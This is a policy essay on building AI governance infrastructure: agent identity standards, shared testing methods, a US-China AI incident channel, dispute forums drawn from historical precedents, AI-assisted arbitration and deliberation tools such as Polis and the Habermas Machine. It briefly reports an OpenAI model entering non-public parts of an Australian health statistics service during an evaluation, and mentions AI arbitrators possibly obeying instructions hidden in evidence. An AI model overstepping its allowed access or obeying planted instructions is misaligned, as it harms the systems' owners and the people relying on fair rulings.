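The internet still depends on choices engineers made more than forty years ago. The version of the Internet Protocol they published in 1981 allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one per person alive today. In 1995 the IETF specified a replacement with vastly more addresses, and in 2011 the central pool of old addresses ran out. Only about half of Google's users connect through the replacement.

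IPv4 and IPv6 are not directly compatible, so a company that switched to IPv6 early still had to support IPv4. Engineers also found ways for many devices to share an address, which made the shortage of IPv4 addresses tolerable. Installed equipment can also make a standard hard to change. During testing of TLS 1.3, some network devices broke connections that used an unfamiliar version number, so the final protocol labels its connections with the previous version's number.

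Email shows what happens when a protocol does not verify senders' identities. The 1982 standard let any sender claim any address, which did little harm among a few thousand researchers but later greatly helped spammers and fraudsters. Engineers began adding ways to check senders in the 2000s, but Google and Yahoo did not require bulk senders to use them until February 2024.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or writing software with little supervision, are at a similar early stage. If a company's purchasing agent orders 4,000 pumps instead of 40, the supplier needs to know whom the agent was acting for and whether it had permission to spend that much. If the buyer refuses to pay, a court needs a record that neither side could have altered.

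Three kinds of standard would help:

- **Identity:** a credential that the agent presents and the supplier can check.
- **Attribution:** a signed record that connects each action to the person or company that authorised it.
- **Liability hooks:** details that let a court or insurer assign responsibility, much as a number plate connects a car to its registered keeper.

Chesterman argues that minimal transparency rules should keep the actions of AI systems attributable to people, companies or states. A standard can specify how to record who authorised an agent, but legislators and courts still have to decide who is liable for any harm it causes.

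Companies are already setting some of the technical conventions. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, in November 2024, and Google released a protocol for communication between agents in April 2025. Anthropic's first version had no standard way for a remote tool to check a caller's permissions. A revision added one four months later, when few systems depended on the protocol. The same change would be much harder to make with millions of agents in use.

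An identity standard could also lock in a poor design. It isn't clear whether an agent is still the same one after someone copies it, changes its instructions or moves it to a different model. A record of everything an agent does would reveal a great deal about its user. It would be safer to begin by identifying the person or company responsible for the agent, and only for actions such as payments and contracts.

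Finance has a precedent for a standard that arrived too late. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out who was exposed to it, because firms had no common way to identify its many subsidiaries. ISO published a 20-character code for legal entities in 2012. Getting the code adopted took longer than writing it, and EU rules made it a condition of many securities trades only from January 2018.

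### Testing frontier models

Governments also need common ways to test the most capable models. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task on 10% of its attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will report a 10% success rate, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report 65% if the attempts are independent. A shared method has to specify the number of attempts, the tools and computing time allowed, whether the company's safety filters are on, and who judges the result.

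*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would set safety standards for advanced models, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. It noted that ISO had begun to write AI standards but that there was little accompanying oversight or certification. It also warned that rapid progress would make it hard for any such body to keep up.

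Governments chose to coordinate through a loose network of AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first institutes in November 2023, around the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. A year later in San Francisco, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Union launched the international network, which did not include China. Its members ran joint tests to find out why their results differed.

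The politics then changed. The 2025 Paris summit had "action" in its title instead of "safety", and Chesterman writes that many who attended found it closer to a trade show. That February, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and focused it on crime and national security. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also took on guarding against what the US government sees as burdensome foreign regulation. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

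One advantage of the narrower focus is that governments that disagree about how much to regulate AI can still agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone build a weapon. The staff and working relationships also remained after the name changes. But the network cannot make a company hand over a model, and a method that works without China's participation may not satisfy China when its agreement is needed. The standards that Britain's institute plans to publish before the G20 meets in Miami could reach a wider group of governments, though each would still have to decide whether to use them.

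### Which standards can wait

AI could already do much of the drafting. It could compare a text with existing standards, sort thousands of comments, and help experts who have never written a standard. But even if the year spent drafting EN 18286 had been pure writing and AI had made it ten times faster, the standard would still have taken about 30 months from the Commission's request instead of 41.

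In practice the time saved would be smaller, because experts spend much of the drafting stage arguing. Each company wants the standard to match what it already does, so that its competitors bear the cost of changing. AI could suggest compromises, but it cannot make a company accept one that helps a rival. The code of practice shows that giving somebody the authority to settle disputes may save more time than better drafting tools.

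The best reason to delay setting a standard is that an early one may lock in the wrong measure. The AI Futures Project's preferred indicator of progress lost its standing within months in 2026, much faster than any standards committee works. This is a form of Collingridge's dilemma, and it affects some standards much more than others.

| Standard | Who needs it | Cost of an early mistake | When |
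|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions, such as "AI-led research" | Regulators, treaty drafters, labs | Low if labs keep the underlying data | Now |
| Incident report format | Governments that warn each other | Low, since they can add fields | Now |
| Test methods | Institutes that compare models | Low if reports state the version used | Now, with frequent revision |
| Agent identity | Courts, insurers, businesses | High once millions of agents use it | A small version now |
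| Pass marks and capability limits | Licensing authorities | High if a law copies the number | Later |
| Guidance for particular industries | Companies and their auditors | Moderate | Later |

Definitions come first because people cannot compare figures without them. Anthropic's 26% for AI-led research is a share of the company's work, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on certain tasks, so the two figures don't show which lab has automated more. A government that wanted to act when AI research passed some level of automation would have to agree on how to measure automation before it could set the level.

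Incident formats can start small and be extended later. In 1999, security researchers began giving each publicly known software flaw a common number, so that people using different products could tell whether they were discussing the same flaw. The first list had 321 entries. The number format allowed for only 9,999 flaws a year, which turned out to be too few, so the organisers lengthened it in 2014. Software that assumed four digits needed updating, but nobody had to renegotiate what counted as a flaw.

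Setting a pass mark requires a judgement about how much danger is acceptable. An institute can publish a method for measuring how much a model helps an amateur make a pathogen, and leave the acceptable score to a regulator who can change it quickly. Engineers could then improve the test without reopening the political argument over the limit, which politicians could tighten without waiting for a standards committee.

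Legislators can also let a law take effect before its standards are finished. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications when standards bodies fail to deliver, and a system that follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, just as if it followed a standard. A law on frontier models could require a regulator to have interim specifications ready on the day the duties begin, and let a standards body replace them later.

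## Incident channels and dispute forums

A shared format for incident reports is useful only if someone sends the report and someone on the other side is on duty to read it. An incident channel is a standing line through which governments warn each other of dangerous events. A dispute forum is a body or procedure that settles disagreements between the parties to an agreement, such as whether one of them broke it. Both have to work when the parties trust each other least, but governments need a warning within hours and can often wait months for a ruling.

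In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. As an American ally, Australia could safely accept the explanation. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, the ministry's security staff would have seen an intrusion from an American company, with no quick way to tell a badly run test from an attack.

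### The parts of a channel

Whoever designs a channel must decide who may send an alert, what obliges them to send it, who receives it and what happens next. Governments have answered these questions quite differently.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the American government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long settlement offer from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow on 20 June 1963, and it was working by 30 August. The hotline carried only text, which gave leaders time to think and translators exact wording to work from. Operators sent test messages every hour to catch faults before anyone needed the line.

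The hotline's first serious use came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet vessels were watching the American fleet and might have taken the aircraft for the start of an intervention.

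The 1963 agreement left it to the leaders to decide when to send a message. That suits a war that everyone can see, but an AI incident is more likely to begin inside a company, and a president may be among the last to hear of it. A second agreement, in 1971, offers a better model for AI because each government promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The word "unexplained" is worth copying because engineers may need weeks to find out why an AI system did something, and a duty to report that began only then would come too late.

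The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with confrontations between American and Soviet warships, which had been harassing each other for years. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement banned mock attacks, gave captains common signals to announce their manoeuvres, and had the navies exchange information about collisions through their attachés. Officers from both sides also met privately every year to review incidents. The meetings continued through the hostile early 1980s, probably because the officers could discuss seamanship without making political concessions. But the Soviet Union had taken more than two years just to accept the American invitation to talk.

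A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and other countries learned of it only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, members of the IAEA adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on emergency assistance. Experts had drafted both in four weeks that summer, with the help of guidelines the agency had issued in 1984 and 1985. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and it did so a month after its adoption.

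The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify others when an accident could spread enough radioactive material across a border to matter for another country's safety. The state must report the time, place and nature of the accident, then add details such as the weather and the likely cause. But the state where the accident happens decides whether the release is significant enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that any accident had happened there, and no other country admitted to one. The doses in Europe were harmless, so whoever released the ruthenium could argue that the convention did not require a report.

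| Channel | Who sends | Trigger | Who receives | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Leaders | None; leaders decide | Operators on duty at all hours, who pass messages to the leader | A reply, if the leader chooses |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Captains and navies | Listed manoeuvres; collisions | Nearby ships; naval attachés | A yearly review by officers |
| Early notification, 1986 | The state where the accident happens | A release that could affect safety abroad | States at risk and the IAEA | Further details; help on request |
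| US-China AI channel, 2026 | Either government | "AI incidents", with no public definition | Not announced | Not announced |

The trigger for an alert is the hardest part to get right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country's labs record 1,000 security incidents a year and a rival could mistake five of them for an attack. A rule that flags all five and 2% of the other 995 produces about 25 alerts a year, about 20 of them unnecessary. A duty officer can easily handle an alert every two weeks, but a president who had to handle each one would soon stop taking them seriously.

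The superpowers eventually separated routine notices from messages between leaders. In 1988 they opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, where staff exchange routine notices at all hours, while the leaders kept the hotline. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START alone. This traffic keeps the staff in practice and makes a sudden silence easy to notice.

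### The American-Chinese AI channel

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under President Biden. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Both sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion. Within a week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments agreed on an incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI.

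Each government published a sentence or two about the channel. The two statements, printed together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents" and the White House wrote "SI incidents", because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Neither statement defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the original American proposal covered incidents that count as threats to national security, which is the closest thing to a public threshold. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other.

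According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on the 10th that the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what either side should do after an alert.

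The hour-long meeting on 19 November did not publicly settle any of this. Its main result on AI, as Bessent described it afterwards in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the agreement. It records Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and a joint decision to draw up an action plan for overall relations. Neither account mentions the incident channel, or a separate session of the AI dialogue that both governments had scheduled for November.

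Officials may have agreed on more in private, and some details of a crisis line should stay secret. Still, the superpowers' hotline was running ten weeks after they agreed on it. In early December, ten weeks after the agreement on the AI channel, there was no public sign that anyone was staffing it. The leaders' next chance to settle the matter is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

One open question is whether the channel would belong to the two militaries, to civilian cyber agencies or to the trade officials who negotiated it. China's commerce ministry described the September talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials meet often, which helps, but if the channel belonged to them, a trade dispute could interrupt the discussion of AI accidents. The current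 trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, as Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The two militaries are also working on crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on the subject. If an AI incident looked like a cyberattack, each side would need to know which of the two lines to use.

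The channel also needs a domestic rule that requires labs to report incidents to the government within hours, even if they do not yet understand the cause. In the Australian case, the first people in a position to know what had happened worked at OpenAI. An American duty officer could explain such an intrusion to Beijing only if the lab had already told the government.

The two countries' record with earlier lines is discouraging. They agreed in 2008 to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries, but when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a secure call between the defence chiefs. China had suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and these resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. American officials tend to see such lines as a safeguard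 for when relations are bad, while Chinese officials have more often treated them as something that good relations make possible. Chinese officials have also worried that the safeguard would encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

Routine use might help with that problem, but better equipment would not fix it. The two sides could exchange a test message every day and a harmless technical notice every week, and agree that sending an alert is not an admission of fault. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow cited by EconoTimes, similarly suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thinks the larger gap is that the countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Joint exercises with invented incidents would show where their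 criteria differ.

American policy leaves room for a line between two duty officers, because it needs no global regulator. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

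### What a dispute is about

Disputes under an agreement on AI training can raise questions of fact, interpretation and compensation, and a forum that handles one of these well may handle the others poorly. Suppose both governments have joined such an agreement, and a record from a Chinese data centre fails an inspector's check. Whether a forbidden training run took place is a question of fact. The owner might admit the run but argue that the agreement covers only new models and this was an update to an old one, which is a question of interpretation. If the updated model then damages a bank in Singapore, somebody has to decide on compensation.

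| Forum | Main task | Who decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank inquiry, 1904–05 | Facts | Five admirals from five countries | Reported about four months after the incident |
| Standing Consultative Commission, from 1973 | Interpretation and compliance | The two governments, by agreement | Settled small disputes; stalled on a large one |
| Iran-US Claims Tribunal, from 1981 | Compensation | Nine arbitrators, three of them neutral | Awarded American claimants over $2 billion |
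| WTO Appellate Body, from 1995 | Interpretation | Three of its seven members | Stopped working in December 2019 |

In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats at Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently taking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Some fishermen died, and Britain and Russia came close to war. Five years earlier, states at The Hague had agreed on a voluntary procedure for international inquiries into disputed facts, and the two governments used it. The admirals who ran the inquiry found that no torpedo boats had been there. Russia paid £66,000, and the quarrel ended. An AI agent that mistakes its target could cause a similar dispute.

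The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission under their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. It had no neutral members, and the two delegations met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. This arrangement was enough to settle many technical complaints. When the Americans objected that Soviet air-defence radars were operating during missile tests, for example, the practice stopped, and the two sides later agreed on what counted as testing a radar for missile defence.

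The commission could do much less when one side denied an obvious violation. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, but this one stood far inland and faced across Soviet territory. Soviet delegates insisted it was for tracking objects in space. Nobody could overrule them, and the Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989, after its politics had changed. That delay was tolerable because an unfinished radar posed no immediate threat, but a forbidden AI training run could finish in months.

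The Iran-US Claims Tribunal grew out of the hostage crisis. In the Algiers Accords of January 1981, Iran agreed to release 52 Americans, the United States agreed to release Iranian assets, and both accepted a tribunal in The Hague for claims left over from the revolution. The tribunal was able to hold its first meeting that July partly because it could adapt arbitration rules that the United Nations had published in 1976. The accords also set aside $1 billion of Iranian money to pay successful American claimants, and Iran had to top up the account when it ran low.

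The tribunal has survived serious quarrels. In 1984 two of its Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague, and hearings stopped for months. But the rules provided for replacing arbitrators, and an outside authority could choose the neutral ones if the governments could not agree. With these rules in place and the money already in the bank, Iran could obstruct the tribunal without closing it.

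The World Trade Organization (WTO) had no such safeguard. Its Appellate Body heard appeals on how panels had interpreted trade rules, and appointing a member to it required consensus among all WTO countries. The United States complained that the body invented obligations, treated its own past rulings as binding and missed its 90-day deadline. The United States blocked one reappointment in 2016 and every appointment from 2017. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members needed to hear a case. A country that loses before a panel can now file an appeal that nobody can hear, which leaves the ruling without legal force.

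The obvious remedy is a default rule that lets an outside authority fill a vacancy if the members cannot. Such a rule would have kept the Appellate Body open, but it would also have removed the United States' main way to press its complaints. A powerful country that cannot block appointments may leave the organisation or refuse to join. An AI forum would probably need both a default rule and a regular way for governments to correct interpretations they think go too far.

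WTO rules have allowed voluntary arbitration since 1995, which gave some members a fallback for appeals. In 2020 the European Union, China and other members willing to accept rulings they might lose used that clause to create an interim appeal system among themselves. The United States did not join.

### Consent before a dispute

Parties can agree on a forum more easily before they know who will need it, for the same reason the two farmers could agree to share their grain before the harvest. Suppose two governments expect a future dispute over something worth 100. One will hold it and the other will claim it, but neither knows which role it will have. A forum costs each side 5 and is equally likely to favour either. Without a forum, the holder keeps everything, but the quarrel costs each side 20.

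Before the dispute, each government expects 45 with a forum (half of 100, minus 5). Without one, it expects either 80 or a loss of 20, an average of 30, so both prefer the forum. Once the dispute begins, the holder may see that it has only a 10% chance of winning. A forum is then worth 5 to the holder (10% of 100, minus 5), while stalling is worth 80, so it will refuse. These numbers are invented, but the holder can refuse without acting in bad faith, because it sees that it is likely to lose.

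The Claims Tribunal is an exception, since the parties created it during their dispute. They could do so because each held something the other badly wanted, and it still took them more than a year. Few disputes over AI would offer such a trade.

A state that accepts a court's jurisdiction early can still defy its ruling later. The United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, with some reservations. Nicaragua sued it there in 1984 for supporting rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States had tried to exclude the case three days before it began, and it withdrew from the proceedings when the court rejected that attempt. The court ruled against the United States in 1986, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. The earlier consent made a judgment possible, but Nicaragua had no way to enforce it.

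A forum can also fail because nobody uses it. In 1991, states set up a permanent fact-finding commission for violations of the laws of war, but it carried out its first investigation only in 2017, at the request of a European security organisation. Governments at war were reluctant to let outsiders establish what their forces had done. An AI agreement should therefore trigger an inquiry automatically when a record fails several checks, unless both parties agree that none is needed.

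### AI-assisted arbitration

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private provider of dispute resolution, began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The system summarises the claims, lets the parties correct the summary and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. Both parties must agree to use it. Construction was a sensible place to start because the association had a large archive of past decisions for the system to learn from, but no such archive exists for AI treaties.

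Some experimental evidence also exists on AI legal reasoning. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. A sympathetic defendant swayed the judges and precedent hardly did, while GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. In a second study in 2026, on which state's law applied to a car accident, GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while judges did so about half the time.

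Such consistency would appeal to rivals who distrust each other's judges. But both experiments gave the participants a fixed set of facts. In a dispute over AI training, the parties would contest the facts, and a model that reads forged records carefully will still reach the wrong conclusion. Negotiators also leave treaty language vague when they cannot agree, so a ruling that treats the text as settled might give one side something the other had refused to concede. The American complaint against the Appellate Body was largely about such rulings.

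Each side would also distrust an arbitrator built by the other, as it would the other's monitoring devices. The parties could have one model from each country rule separately and accept only the points on which both agree, though this would leave the hardest points open. They would have to keep the models from favouring their makers, and perhaps from following instructions that a party hid in its evidence. A government with private access to the same model could test versions of its case thousands of times until it found one that won.

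Human arbitrators who use AI carelessly also cause problems. In April 2025, a consumer asked an American court to throw out an award, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write it. By the end of that year, researchers had collected hundreds of court cases in which people had filed material invented by AI, often citations to nonexistent cases. In 2025, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body in London, advised arbitrators that they may use AI but should not hand over their decisions to it. French law requires the arbitrator in a domestic arbitration to be a natural person.

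AI would help most with large numbers of similar claims. The Claims Tribunal received about 2,800 claims for less than $250,000 each. It had resolved only some of them when the two governments settled the rest for a lump sum of $105 million in 1990. AI could sort such claims and propose amounts within weeks, leaving people to review the unusual ones. This is a good reason not to design a large compensation tribunal today.

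### What to set up first

An incident channel meets nearly every test for starting now. An accident could happen this month, long before AI can improve the channel's design. The human part of the work is short, since Bessent's proposal became an agreement in less than a week. Mistakes are easy to correct, because officials can change a threshold or a contact list by exchanging letters. But the channel is almost worthless until it reaches the last stage of readiness, with staff on duty. If officials have to look for a telephone number during an incident, the other side may decide it is under attack before they call.

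Fact-finding should come next, because evidence disappears. Labs overwrite logs, staff leave, and owners can wipe or move chips. A full court is unnecessary for this. The parties could begin with a procedure that fits on one page, with deadlines that they would have to negotiate:

1. Within 24 hours of a complaint, the accused side preserves the relevant logs and equipment.
2. Within three days, technical staff from both sides meet and try to explain the failed check.
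3. If they cannot, a panel of three experts gets two weeks to report on the facts alone. Each side picks one expert, and the parties draw the third by lot from a list that both approved in advance.
4. Until the panel reports, the computers in question run only work that inspectors have already approved.

The last step gives the accused side a reason to cooperate, but a government could abuse it by filing ten weak complaints in a row, restricting a rival's data centre for nearly six months. One defence is to make the complaining side restrict an equal amount of its own computing power until the panel reports. A government that feared a secret training run would probably accept that restriction, while one that only wanted to slow a competitor would gain much less from complaining.

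A private commission like the one in Geneva can handle interpretation at first, provided that the agreement also specifies what happens if the commission stalls. Compensation can wait longest, because money claims can be settled reasonably well even after a long delay. The Claims Tribunal was still hearing disputes between the two governments more than forty years after the revolution. Governments would still be wise to agree early on where the money will come from, since the fund in The Hague was as important as the arbitrators in getting people paid.

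## Tools for collective decisions

Before governments can keep an agreement, they have to find terms that enough people will accept. Tools for this range from citizens' assemblies, which are decades old, to AI delegates that bargain for their users. Much of the newer software improves every few months, so it seems these tools can wait.

Suppose a government has eight weeks to decide whether to accept slower economic growth in return for a joint limit on automated AI research. Software could sort a million opinions in an afternoon, but officials would still have to decide whose opinions to collect and what to do if the result was unwelcome.

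### Citizens' assemblies

Organisers of a citizens' assembly draw its members by lot, then adjust the selection to match the wider population on characteristics such as age and ethnicity. The members, usually between a dozen and 250 people, hear experts, discuss the question over several days or weekends, and vote on recommendations.

The first large modern citizens' assembly met in British Columbia in 2004. In 2020, Chwalisz counted 289 such processes for the OECD, some of them much older. Pope reports in *Why isn't everyone doing this?* that the OECD's count had reached 716 when it ended in 2023, and Germany alone held 58 in 2025.

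Ireland made assemblies famous by holding them before its referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. Irish politicians widely accepted that the law had to change but feared a backlash. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) explains that the assemblies let politicians share responsibility for the change with a group of well-informed citizens.

Most governments do much less with the results. Pfeffer and his colleagues examined 488 recommendations from six climate assemblies in western Europe and estimated what would have happened without each one. In France, about one in three recommendations affected a decision, often after officials had weakened it. Two of the other five assemblies had a minimal effect and three had none. Governments or parliaments ignored or rejected about six in ten of the recommendations that had no effect, and the rest added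 little to existing plans.

Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, report a more favorable result for France, finding that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations as written and another 51% in modified form. The two studies measure different things, since France might have adopted some of these policies without the convention. A government can truthfully say it adopted most of an assembly's proposals even if the assembly changed few of its decisions.

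France did better than the others because President Macron had promised to send the proposals to parliament or a referendum "without filter". The promise attracted so much press attention that ignoring the proposals became embarrassing. The members also had lawyers to help them write proposals that parliament could adopt. Pfeffer and Newig's *Citizens’ Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions* notes that the German assembly had no formal ties to the government or parliament.

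Assemblies may also persuade the public less than their supporters hope. In survey experiments in the United States and Germany, Pfeffer's team told people that various groups had endorsed a costly carbon tax. An assembly's endorsement raised support, but no more than the government's endorsement and less than scientists' endorsement.

### Polis and vTaiwan

An assembly can hold only a few hundred people, but Polis, an open-source website first developed around 2012, can handle tens of thousands. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, reports that the largest, held for the German political movement Aufstehen, had 33,547 participants, who cast over two million votes.

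Participants write short statements and vote on other people's, but cannot reply to them. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that the software then simplifies the table to find groups of people who vote alike, and looks for statements likely to win approval in every group.

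Suppose 80 voters belong to one group and 20 to another. One statement wins the approval of 95% of the large group and 10% of the small one, or 78% of all voters. Another wins 70% in both groups. Ranking by total approval would put the first statement higher. Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates, which gives about 0.10 for the first statement and 0.49 for the second, so it ranks the second higher.

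The best-known user of Polis is vTaiwan, a public consultation process run by Taiwanese volunteers and officials. *Conversation Networks* (2025) describes how people first meet to produce a good range of statements, then vote on them in Polis. Smaller groups turn the areas of agreement into practical recommendations, and officials work these into policy. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, says the first test was in August 2015, on how to regulate Uber.

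vTaiwan has helped to settle some deadlocks, including one over alcohol sales, where the two sides found that each was willing to give the other most of what it wanted. But MIT Technology Review reported that three years after its founding, Taiwan had used it to debate only a couple of dozen bills, and the government did not have to act on the results.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only find agreement on statements that somebody has already written. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator that writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In their experiments, though, the participants never talked to each other. The system worked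 like a mediator who meets each side privately:

1. About five people each spend five minutes writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which statements to show the group.
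5. The participants rank these statements themselves, then each writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system drafts new statements that take account of the critiques. The group ranks them and finally chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The election compares candidate statements in pairs. If three out of five people would rank statement A above statement B, then A beats B, and a statement that beats all the others wins. This keeps several nearly identical statements from splitting the vote. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

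The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one person in each to write statements for the other five. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, though they had some training and could earn a bonus. They could not revise their statements after hearing critiques. The machine's statements were also about 20% longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

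Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, roughly as if one person in every fifth group had joined the majority. In a separate experiment where people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement did not change.

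Opinions converged both in rounds where the machine's statement won and in rounds where the human mediator's did, so much of the benefit may come from having a mediator at all. The machine's clearest advantage was speed. It wrote statements in seconds, while people needed several minutes.

The statements represented minority views fairly well. In divided groups, the minority averaged 29% of members. Its views carried about that much weight in the first statements and 36% after the critiques.

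The researchers repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for an hour a week for three weeks. Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. Participants heard no expert evidence, and no policy depended on what they said.

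### Larger groups and AI delegates

The model behind the Habermas Machine was already dated in 2024, but better models do not remove all of the system's problems. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a reassessment, says the team did not intend the machine's statements to be binding. The system assumes that people give their honest opinions, and the team does not know whether they would do so if a real decision depended on it.

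They also warn that a statement written to please thousands of people could be too bland to be useful. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then combining the groups ten at a time. Participants could check the statements at every level.

Fair treatment in a group of five also might not extend to a large group. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model was worse at representing people who thought they held a minority view than at representing everyone else. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) accepts this finding and adds that the order in which a model reads the opinions can affect the summary.

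Other critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted discussion to be organised around reaching consensus, and that pursuing it may undermine people's freedom to speak for themselves. Designers also disagree about what a consensus is. The prompt in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) instructs a model to respect the majority's decision, whereas the Habermas Machine ended up giving critics extra weight. Engineers are making choices that a constitution would normally settle.

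Many people may not want to take part in discussions facilitated by AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a discussion if AI facilitated it, especially if they already distrusted AI. The survey did not test real AI mediation, so some of this reluctance might fade with experience.

AI delegates would let people take part in discussions without being present. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, remembers the answers and joins discussions on the user's behalf. The agent writes an opinion, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks the proposals. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to whatever seems most likely to misrepresent them.

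By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions in the comparison came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Low and colleagues suspect that the underlying model's views were replacing the users' own. If so, the result of a vote among a million delegates could largely reflect the opinion of one model.

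### Forethought's sketches

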